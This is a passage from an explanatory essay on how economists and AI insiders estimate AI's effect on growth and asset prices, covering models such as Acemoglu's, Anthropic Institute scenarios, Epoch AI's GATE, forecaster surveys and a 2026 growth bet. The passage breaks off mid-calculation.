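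Two numbers account for most of that result. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of what an innovation saves, because competition forces them to pass on the rest in lower prices. He judged that this share then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals copy the innovation, while society keeps the saving for good. If a is the initial share, λ the rate at which it shrinks and d the discount rate minus the growth rate of the economy, a simplified version of the calculation is

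innovators' share of the total gain = a × d / (d + λ)

Suppose an innovation saves $1 a year forever and the discount rate, d, is 9 percent. The total saving is worth $11.11 today. The innovator's share starts at 7 cents a year and shrinks quickly, so it is worth only 24 cents today, or 2.2 percent of the total.

The 2 percent estimate is innovators' average share of the gains from all innovations, not investors' rate of return. A few firms can keep much more than the average, and 2 percent of a huge gain can still be a large sum. The estimate also depends on how fast rivals catch up. If profits eroded by 5 percent a year instead of 20, the same formula would give innovators 4.5 percent. Even then, an investor who valued a technology by its benefit to society would overestimate the profits more than twentyfold.

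### A boom and bust with rational investors

In Pástor and Veronesi's model, technology shares rise and then fall even though investors make the best possible use of what they know, so the losses in these booms don't prove that investors were foolish.

A new technology might raise or lower the economy's productivity by an unknown amount, so a few small firms try it first and everyone learns from their results. Uncertainty makes these firms more valuable because growth compounds, so the best outcomes are much further above the average than the worst are below it. For example, suppose a company worth $100 has equal chances of growing 0 or 20 percent a year for 15 years. Its average final value is about $820, while a company certain to grow 10 percent a year would end up at $418.

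At this stage investors demand little extra return for the risk, because the new firms are a tiny part of their wealth. If the firms do well, investors expect higher profits, which raises share prices, and the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt the technology. Once it does, a disappointment would hurt almost everything investors own. They can no longer avoid the risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the same expected profits.

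The switch appears as a change of sign in the model's pricing formula. The logarithm of the new firms' price, relative to the capital they have invested, includes a term for uncertainty:

- **if adoption is certain not to happen:** + ½ × A² × σ²
- **just after adoption:** + ½ × (1 − 2γ) × A² × σ²

Here σ² measures the remaining uncertainty about the technology's effect on productivity, A increases with the time that effect has to compound, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, so the coefficient on A²σ² goes from +0.5 to −3.5. Good news about profits dominates at first, but the higher required return dominates later, so prices rise and then fall.

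Investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model never expect the bust. Across 50,000 simulated histories, they earned on average exactly the returns they expected. The whole economy adopted the technology in only about 2 percent of the histories, and the boom and bust appears when only those are averaged. People looking back at a technological revolution see a bubble because they know, as investors at the time did not, that the technology succeeded.

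The internet boom matches several of the model's predictions. Between 1997 and 2002, the sensitivity of NASDAQ shares to the rest of the market doubled, as it should if their risk was becoming economy-wide. But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found that the model's fall in share prices depends on assuming that the economy makes a single decision about adoption on a fixed date. Near that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting the technology to adopting it immediately, so the risk jumps. When they let adoption happen whenever it was worthwhile, the risk rose gradually and share prices climbed throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had reported similar results for both versions because they looked at prices relative to invested capital, a ratio that falls in the second version only because capital grows faster than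 prices.

Gutierrez and Ready also found that prices and expected profits fell together in the dot-com crash, whereas under the model prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising. The railway mania fits the model no better, since revenue on the new lines was far below what promoters had promised. Odlyzko argues that investors could have predicted the shortfall from published figures on demand for transport.

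Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), economists at the European Central Bank, argue in the blog post *The AI boom* that a correction in AI shares is likely whether investors are rational or overconfident, though nobody can know when. Their argument about rational investors relies on the model by Pástor and Veronesi, so Gutierrez and Ready's criticism of that model weakens this part of their case. Overconfidence or disappointing profits could still cause a crash.

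### Installation, crash and deployment

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological change, divides each technological revolution into two periods. During installation, investors pay for many experiments and too much infrastructure, and a bubble forms and bursts. During deployment, companies put the surviving technology to use across the economy. If governments guide this period well, it becomes a "golden age" whose benefits spread widely. Perez sees the crash as part of the process, because the speculation before it pays for infrastructure that more cautious investors would not have funded.

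British railways in the 1840s fit this account well. Share prices reached their low at the end of 1849, and 25 years of rapid growth began soon afterwards, although historians disagree about how much the railways contributed. Other episodes fit it less well. After the 1929 crash, the golden age that Perez identifies did not begin until about 1950, after a depression and a world war. Britain also had another huge railway mania in the 1860s, when deployment was well under way by Perez's dates. According to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022), it added about as many miles of line as the mania of the 1840s.

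People who use the theory also disagree about where the world is now. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, treats the two decades after the dot-com crash as the golden age of the internet. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), Perez describes AI as the latest part of the information revolution and says that revolution's golden age is still to come, if governments act. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Perez's view that the next revolution may come from combining AI with biotechnology and new materials. If a golden age can start right after a crash, start twenty years later, or still not have started after twenty-five, the theory gives little help in dating a boom or a crash. It is more useful as a reminder that a technology can keep spreading after a crash.

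### Which booms people remember

Any list of famous booms is a biased sample. People remember the 1840s and the 1990s because share prices crashed and because railways and the internet went on to change the world. A boom that gave investors steady returns is less memorable, so the list probably exaggerates how often booms end in losses. It also leaves out technologies that failed, as does the history of steam, electricity and computers.

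The British railway mania of the 1830s is one of the missing cases. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes it as giant, wildly speculative and profitable for investors. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but spending on railways reached 2 percent of GDP in 1839, and the lines begun during the boom did well once they opened. Within a few years, people thought investors had given up too soon. Investors in the 1840s had therefore already heard sceptics predict ruin and seen them proved wrong, which made the next boom worse.

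## Calibrated models: what the assumptions imply in numbers

Economists also estimate AI's effects with calibrated models, which are sets of equations whose inputs come from measurements, or from judgement when no measurements exist. Their results range from a productivity gain of less than 1 percent over ten years to world growth of 23 percent in one year. Most of that range comes from differences in the inputs, and simple arithmetic often shows which input matters most.

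### Acemoglu's ten-year calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) relies on Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, when a technology cuts the cost of some tasks, total productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of GDP times the percentage saving. If the tasks make up 5 percent of GDP and become 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5 percent.

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of US work tasks. A study of computer vision suggests that companies could profitably automate about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In early experiments with AI tools for writing and customer service, the average saving was about 27 percent of labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving on their total cost is about 14.4 percent.

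4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% higher TFP after ten years

Acemoglu thinks the true figure is closer to 0.5 percent, because the experiments tested fairly easy tasks and AI will probably save less on harder ones. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for GDP, which also rises with the extra investment, as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

The table shows what it would take to get a larger answer from the same formula.

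| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| AI saves twice as much labour | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Companies automate all the exposed tasks | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| AI affects half of all tasks, with the same saving | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| AI affects half of all tasks and saves 80% of their labour costs | 21% | 2.0% |
| AI does all human work for nothing | 53% | 4.4% |

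Even the last row is far below explosive growth, so no inputs could make this formula produce it. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. When changes are large, weak links reduce the gain, while extra machines and workers who move to other tasks increase it. The calculation is a reasonable estimate for AI that resembles the tools in those early experiments, but we can't use it to judge whether much more capable AI would cause explosive growth.

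*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but excludes the most important ones at the start. The criticism of scope is fair, because multiplying two numbers does not account for AI that speeds up research. The inputs are also open to dispute. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same method but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A different cut-off would change the exposed share of the economy, and the final estimate in proportion.

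### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the US economy up to the start of 2030, and add investment, wages and unemployment. The paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude and so has a commercial interest in what people expect of AI. One of the paper's starting measurements also comes from data on how people use Claude at work.

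In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of US workers. It affects everyone else, from electricians to care workers, only through wages and demand for their work. Without AI, GDP in the model would grow 2 percent a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
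| Share of all human tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
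| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages relative to the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages relative to the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The approximate TFP gain is labour's 60 percent share of income times the first three assumptions, with the productivity gain in logarithms:

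- **modest:** 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.7%
- **extreme:** 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 14.4%

The modest scenario's result is close to Acemoglu's, although it arrives sooner. Each assumption is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the assumptions multiply, so the TFP gain is twenty times as large. Moderate disagreements about each assumption can therefore lead to a very large disagreement about GDP.

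GDP rises by more than TFP because automated work needs machines. In the substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1 percent above its no-AI path and the capital stock is 13.8 percent above. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so the extra capital accounts for roughly 5 percentage points of the 8.3 percent rise in GDP.

The results therefore depend heavily on how much capital investors supply. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. If it rose only 1 percent, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario would fall from 32 to 21 percent, and average wages would be 9 percent below the no-AI path instead of 10 percent above it. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would be 43 percent higher and average wages 30 percent higher. Nobody has measured how investors would respond to an AI boom of this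 size, so the uncertainty within the extreme scenario is larger than the difference between the modest and substantial scenarios.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks also affects how many workers have to find other work. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means that when AI helps someone do a task faster, about half of the labour saved goes into doing more of that task and the rest becomes available for other work. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while some published estimates are above one.

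Unemployment rises in the model because cognitive wages fall slowly and people find it hard to change occupation. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would be only 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent below the no-AI path. Under the main assumptions, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, and nearly all of the additional GDP goes to owners of capital.

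The scenarios share a starting point, so nearly all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of human tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. To reach the 2030 figures, that share would have to grow by an average of about 35 percent a year in the modest scenario, 85 percent in the substantial one and 140 percent in the extreme one. Because these rates differ so widely, the share of tasks done with AI is a better early indicator than GDP, if statisticians can measure it consistently.

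The Anthropic Institute also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. Among those who answered every question, the median set of answers implies GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Answers from the middle half of respondents imply gains of 3 to 19 percent.

Faster research contributes very little in this model. Research receives a fixed share of GDP at any given date, so a 5 percent larger economy has a 5 percent larger research budget, which raises TFP growth from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. New ideas don't make AI more capable either, because each scenario sets AI's progress in advance. Korinek also co-authored the model by Davidson and colleagues in which automated research produces a singularity within six years. The results differ because the economists built the two models differently,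 and Korinek and colleagues say their own estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound.

The model also leaves out business cycles, financial disruption, rapid progress in robotics and the effects of falling demand. AI's reach and use follow smooth curves in every scenario, so none includes a boom, a crash or a stall. If 18 percent of cognitive workers were unemployed, they would probably spend less and some would default on their mortgages, which could cause a recession that the model can't produce. The extreme scenario is therefore a poor guide to what the economy would be like in 2029, even if its assumptions about AI were right.

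Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the work, reports that economists who read a draft disagreed about which scenarios were realistic. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible. Acemoglu and Moll were among those who commented, though Anthropic did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

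### GATE and the case for enormous investment

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios take AI's progress as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead derives it from investment in a model of the world economy. The model has three modules:

- The AI development module converts spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software.
- The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them.
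- The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, people and capital to produce output, some of which pays for more AI.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that people get the most value from consumption over time. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much computing power it takes to automate each task.

With the default inputs, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, by comparison, had a planned total of $500 billion. The planner would have invested so much because people worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from work. If AI could eventually do all of that work, bringing full automation forward by six months would be worth very roughly $25 trillion.

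On the model's default path, world output grows 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely.

Epoch AI tested whether three additional obstacles would make growth more ordinary. The obstacles are that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and that workers who lose their tasks never move to other tasks. With all three in place, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. With only the first two, initial investment falls only to about 15 percent of world output.

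Epoch AI takes the gap between this figure and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap could equally mean that the model is wrong, and Epoch AI accepts that investors may see problems the model leaves out. Growth in GATE depends on investment, so a model that overestimates first-year investment by a factor of 50 or more is weak evidence about growth in later years. The finding that growth accelerates well before full automation is more robust, since it holds despite the three obstacles. But Epoch AI did not test slow adoption or a shortage of robots. In GATE, full automation means that AI can do every task, whether or not anyone uses it.

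Some omissions make the model too cautious. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that the model leaves out technological progress outside AI, partly because including it could make output infinite and the planner's problem very hard to solve. Some AI researchers also object that GATE can't represent an explosion driven by the software feedback loop alone. Other omissions, such as shortages of training data and the difference between cognitive and physical tasks, make the model too optimistic.

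In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's realistic treatment of computing. In the model, a better chip design improves only newly bought hardware, while better software improves every machine already running. His main criticism was that GATE holds constant how well AI and people complement each other. AI might first make experienced staff more valuable by doing routine work, and later replace them, so holding this constant could give misleading results.

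Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as work still needed before GATE can produce realistic predictions. For now, GATE is more useful for comparing the effects of different assumptions than for predicting the growth rate in any given year.

### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In the model, the maximum task complexity that machines can handle rises exponentially. As *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains, the scenarios differ mainly in how the complexity of human work is distributed. Some tasks always remain for people if that complexity has no upper limit, but if it has one, machines reach it on a definite date.

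In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.5, this gives growth of about 2 percent, following the same relationship as in Jones and Tonetti's equation. In two AGI scenarios, machines take over all tasks, within 20 years in one and within 5 in the other. These timelines match the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. Growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year in both scenarios.

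Wages depend on how fast investment adds machines compared with how fast automation adds tasks they can do. If automation gets too far ahead, there are too few machines for the automated tasks, so people do the same work as machines and earn what a machine would. This can happen while many tasks still need people. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, machines do 61 percent of tasks at the start. If that share jumped overnight to more than 82 percent, with no new machines, wages would fall to about a third of their initial level.

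In a fourth scenario, machines quickly automate a large share of tasks, then progress slowly because the remaining tasks are much harder. Wages collapse, but they start to rise again after about nine years, when investment catches up. Someone who saw only the first five years could easily mistake this path for the arrival of full AGI.

The 18 percent figure comes from a short formula. Once machines can do everything, long-run growth is

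(A − δ − ρ) / η = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18%

Here A is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, δ is the share that wears out, ρ measures people's impatience, and η measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. If a dollar of machines produced 30 cents a year instead of 50, growth would be 8 percent.

On these inputs, people would save 56 percent of economic output. If they saved 30 percent, growth would be 5 percent, and if they saved 20 percent, they could only replace worn-out machines. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, find that saving 20 percent could be enough for explosive growth, because they expect far more output from each dollar spent on AI workers. Both models assume that machines can do all human work.

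In another version of their model, Korinek and Suh add a natural resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounts for 10 percent of production. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about 10 years, labor loses its scarcity value after 25, and growth eventually stops. This version has no technological progress that would let the economy use fewer resources. In a version where research is automated instead, output can become infinite in finite time.

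### From scenarios to a forecast

| | Horizon | What AI automates | Does research feed back? | Result | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years, US | 4.6% of tasks | No | TFP up 0.66% | AI far more capable than the tools in early experiments, or AI that speeds up research |
| Korinek and colleagues | To 2030, US | Cognitive work only; people use AI for 4%, 12% or 30% of all tasks | Very little | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% above the no-AI path | A financial crisis, a fall in demand, scarce capital or capable robots |
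| *GATE* | Decades, world | Eventually all tasks | Yes, for chips and software only | Growth of 23% in 2027 by default | Cautious investors, slow adoption, or shortages of robots or data |
| Korinek and Suh | Decades, a stylised economy | 1% of remaining tasks a year, or everything in 5 or 20 years | Only in an extension | Growth of 2%, or 18% after full automation | Low saving, less productive machines or scarce natural resources |

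The results of the last three models differ mainly because of how much work AI takes over, how quickly it does so, and how much people invest. The elasticity of substitution explains little of the difference, since it is 0.5 in both papers that Korinek co-wrote and the default in GATE is equivalent to about 0.6.

If such results are averaged into a single forecast, the forecast depends on which scenarios were included. The average of the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios is a 14 percent rise in GDP by 2030, but a simple average gives each scenario a one-in-three chance, which the Institute never claimed. Adding a fourth scenario halfway between modest and substantial would have lowered the average to 12 percent, with no new evidence about AI.

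Averaging the results of the three scenarios gives a TFP gain of 6.1 percent, but putting their average inputs into the approximate formula gives 4.1 percent. The average result is higher because the inputs multiply and the extreme scenario dominates, so it doesn't correspond to average assumptions. Averaging across all four models would make even less sense, since they cover different economies and periods, and some report levels while others report growth rates.

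A forecast needs a probability for each outcome, including those that no scenario describes, such as a recession in 2028. Suppose someone thinks the three scenarios cover every outcome and assigns 60 percent to the modest one, 30 percent to the middle one and 10 percent to the extreme one. The expected rise in GDP is then 6.7 percent, and nearly half of it comes from the extreme scenario. This person can consistently say that AI will probably add less than 2 percent to GDP by 2030 and that its expected contribution is several times larger. Moving 10 points of probability from the modest to the extreme scenario raises the expected gain to 9.8 percent. The model can't supply the scenario probabilities, because they depend on how likely its assumptions about AI are to come true.

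## Expert forecasts, insider predictions and bets

Economists can calculate what follows if AI takes over half of all tasks, but how likely that is remains a matter of judgment. Researchers have therefore surveyed economists, AI specialists and people with good forecasting records, and a few people have bet their own money. Median growth forecasts in one large survey are close to recent growth, while several prominent people in AI have talked about rates at least four times as high.

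### A survey of economists, AI specialists and forecasters

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI specialists, 27 work in the AI industry and 25 on AI policy. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics. The survey took eight hours on average.

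Respondents chose between three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, laboratories run by AI make rapid advances in solar cells, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can.
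- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but it did not have to be in use yet. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent.

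The table shows each group's median forecasts for US real GDP growth. Growth "to 2030" is the yearly average for 2025–2029, and growth "to 2050" is the yearly average for 2045–2049. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th-percentile to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

| | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth to 2050 if progress is rapid |
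|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI specialists | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

For growth to 2030 with rapid progress, the range is 1.2 to 5.5 percent for economists and 2.0 to 6.0 percent for superforecasters.

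Economists' headline forecast of 2.5 percent growth is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, but close to the economy's average growth of 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years. The forecast is modest mainly because economists expect modest growth in every scenario. Their median forecasts for 2030 are 2.0 percent with slow AI progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average scenario probabilities gives 2.5 percent. If economists were certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by less than a percentage point.

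The forecasts to 2030 are a weak test of what people think very capable AI would do, because they cover the five years before the scenario's deadline. The forecasts to 2050 are more surprising, because the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent about fifteen years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. Even so, the economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the headline forecast, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

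Economists' most common explanation was that adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was with electricity and computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips, and several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh such obstacles. Some of these respondents doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure.

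A sizeable minority of each group expects faster growth than the group's median forecast. If progress is rapid, 23 percent of economists, 29 percent of superforecasters and 36 percent of AI specialists expect growth of at least 5 percent a year to 2030. They also expect far fewer people to work than the other forecasters do. The economists in this minority forecast that 47 percent of US adults will be in the labour force in 2050 if progress is rapid, while the other economists forecast 58 percent. Among superforecasters, the figures are 30 and 59 percent.

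Some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent a year. Karger and colleagues treated any answer above 30 percent as a possible typing error and asked the expert to check it, though experts could keep their answer.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts but ended up with a sample of 121, including only two from their list of well-known economists. Experienced and North American economists were underrepresented, and giving them more weight lowered the economists' forecast for 2050, assuming rapid progress, from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. The survey also displayed past growth prominently beside each question, which may have pulled answers towards it. It paid people for their time and gave prizes for the best explanations, but not for accuracy.

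The survey is also getting old. Karger and colleagues report that experts on another panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress was more likely but made nearly the same economic forecasts. We would expect this if people think rapid progress makes little difference to growth.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

In his list of published forecasts, Cunningham concluded that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become rather than about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues divided the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts and reached the opposite conclusion.

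| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from economists' own uncertainty. Nearly all of their disagreement is about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. The results for 2050 are almost the same. Economists who consider rapid progress more likely don't expect it to have a larger effect by 2030. Their median growth forecast with rapid progress is 3.3 percent, against 3.5 percent for the rest.

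This result depends on how much people expect growth to differ between the scenarios. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.3 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2.4 percent otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent. Their growth forecasts, each averaged across the two scenarios, then differ by only 0.18 percentage points. If both instead expected growth of 30 percent with rapid progress, the same difference in probabilities would separate their forecasts by 5.5 points.

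Karger's team and Cunningham could therefore both be right about the forecasts they studied. Acemoglu's calculation and Epoch AI's GATE model, both on Cunningham's list, assume very different AI, so much of the gap between them comes from those assumptions. Most of the economists in the survey expect ordinary growth whatever AI can do, so disagreement about AI can't account for much of the variation in their forecasts. Karger's team adds that two people who chose the same scenario may have imagined different AI, for example with better or worse robots, and that their method would count this difference as disagreement about economics.

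### What insiders and institutions have predicted

Cunningham divides forecasters into "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". Almost all the economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while insiders expect much more. Moll and Imas quote several of the best-known insider predictions. The table converts these predictions into levels, as Moll and Imas recommend, and adds two lower figures for comparison.

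| | Annual growth | Size of the economy after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median economist in the survey | 2.5% | 1.3 times |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 1.5–1.6 times |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | 2.6–4 times |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay *Situational Awareness* | 30% or more | 14 times or more |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | 100%, if the economy doubles every year | 1,024 times |

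Douglas advised people in a post to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed it. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year. Three doublings over the decade would require only 23 percent a year, which is far slower but still explosive growth by some definitions.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both said growth could reach these rates, but neither gave a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth can truthfully say it could happen and still give a median forecast of 3 percent. Comparing such statements with survey medians exaggerates the disagreement. Even Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, said he did not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, although the model can produce that rate with reasonable inputs.

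Moll and Imas are usually counted among the sceptics, but their baseline is higher than the median economist's forecast for a world with rapid AI progress. They say that the baseline is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. Still, they consider a doubling of today's growth rate reasonable while arguing publicly against double-digit growth, so someone can doubt explosive growth and also expect AI to have a very large effect.

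The institutional forecasts on Cunningham's list are lower and look more consistent.

| | Extra annual growth from AI | Measure and place |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points | Output per worker, US |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 points | TFP, US |
| European Central Bank economists (2025) | 0.3 points | TFP, euro area |
| IMF economists (2025) | 0.2 points | Productivity, Europe |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 0.15 points | Productivity and GDP, US |

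These forecasts agree partly because forecasters borrowed from one another. The European Central Bank and IMF economists adapted Acemoglu's method, and the Penn Wharton researchers used the same estimate that companies can profitably automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth because Goldman Sachs and others had estimated about that much. If the shared inputs are too low, all of these forecasts are too low, so a dozen of them provide much less evidence than a dozen independent forecasts.

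Forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Aghion and Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his 0.07.

### Why insiders and economists differ

Coey's explanation, that economists take bottlenecks more seriously, fits the survey's finding that forecasters disagree more about AI's effects than about AI itself. But it can't explain why economists disagree so much with one another. Karger and colleagues found larger differences within each group than between groups, and the median forecast to 2030 was 2.5 percent for both AI specialists and economists. The insiders people quote most are probably not typical of those who work on AI.

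Incentives may explain some of the gap. A company raising money for data centres benefits when investors expect enormous growth, and Moll and Imas list motivated reasoning as one possible reason for high forecasts. Economists have incentives too, since a failed forecast of 30 percent growth could damage an academic reputation more than a failed forecast of 2 percent. Both groups' claims therefore deserve caution, but their incentives don't show which forecasts are wrong.

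Moll and Imas's main explanation is that people extrapolate from their surroundings. A programmer at an AI company may have watched AI transform most of their working day, and can easily imagine the same happening in hospitals and on building sites. They also suggest that some people are swayed by the elegance of growth theory. Economists extrapolate too, from a century of growth near 2 percent, and the survey's prominent charts of past growth may have encouraged them to. Both kinds of extrapolation are reasonable when the future resembles the experience they draw on, but whether it will is in dispute.

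Asterisk Magazine attributes the disagreement between forecasters to different starting beliefs, and cites two attempts to bring their views closer together as evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially put the chance at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25 percent. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the experts' was still 25 percent, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

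The tournament covered dozens of subjects, so participants may not have had enough time for this one. The institute therefore organised a smaller collaboration for 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

Such efforts can fail even if everyone is reasonable. Suppose a new argument is twice as likely to appear in a world headed for explosive growth as in one that isn't. Someone who gave explosive growth a 5 percent chance should move to 9.5 percent, and someone who gave it 25 percent should move to 40. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 30. To reach even odds, the first person would need evidence 19 times as likely in the explosive world, while the second would need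 evidence only 3 times as likely.

Asterisk Magazine concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak in this sense, but concedes that the reasoning is close to circular if a weak argument is just one that changes few minds. Different starting beliefs are still the best explanation for why the disagreement has lasted, since 80 hours of discussion should have narrowed differences in information or understanding. Those beliefs could plausibly have come from training in economics or daily work with AI, so this explanation is compatible with the others.

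### The bet on 15 percent growth

The August 2026 *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* pays the fast-growth side if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. William MacAskill staked $10,000 on that outcome, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, for a total of $60,000. Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho $200,000, for a total of $240,000.

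At these odds, someone on the fast-growth side gains $4 for every $1 at risk. If p is the probability of fast growth, the bet breaks even when

p × $240,000 = (1 − p) × $60,000

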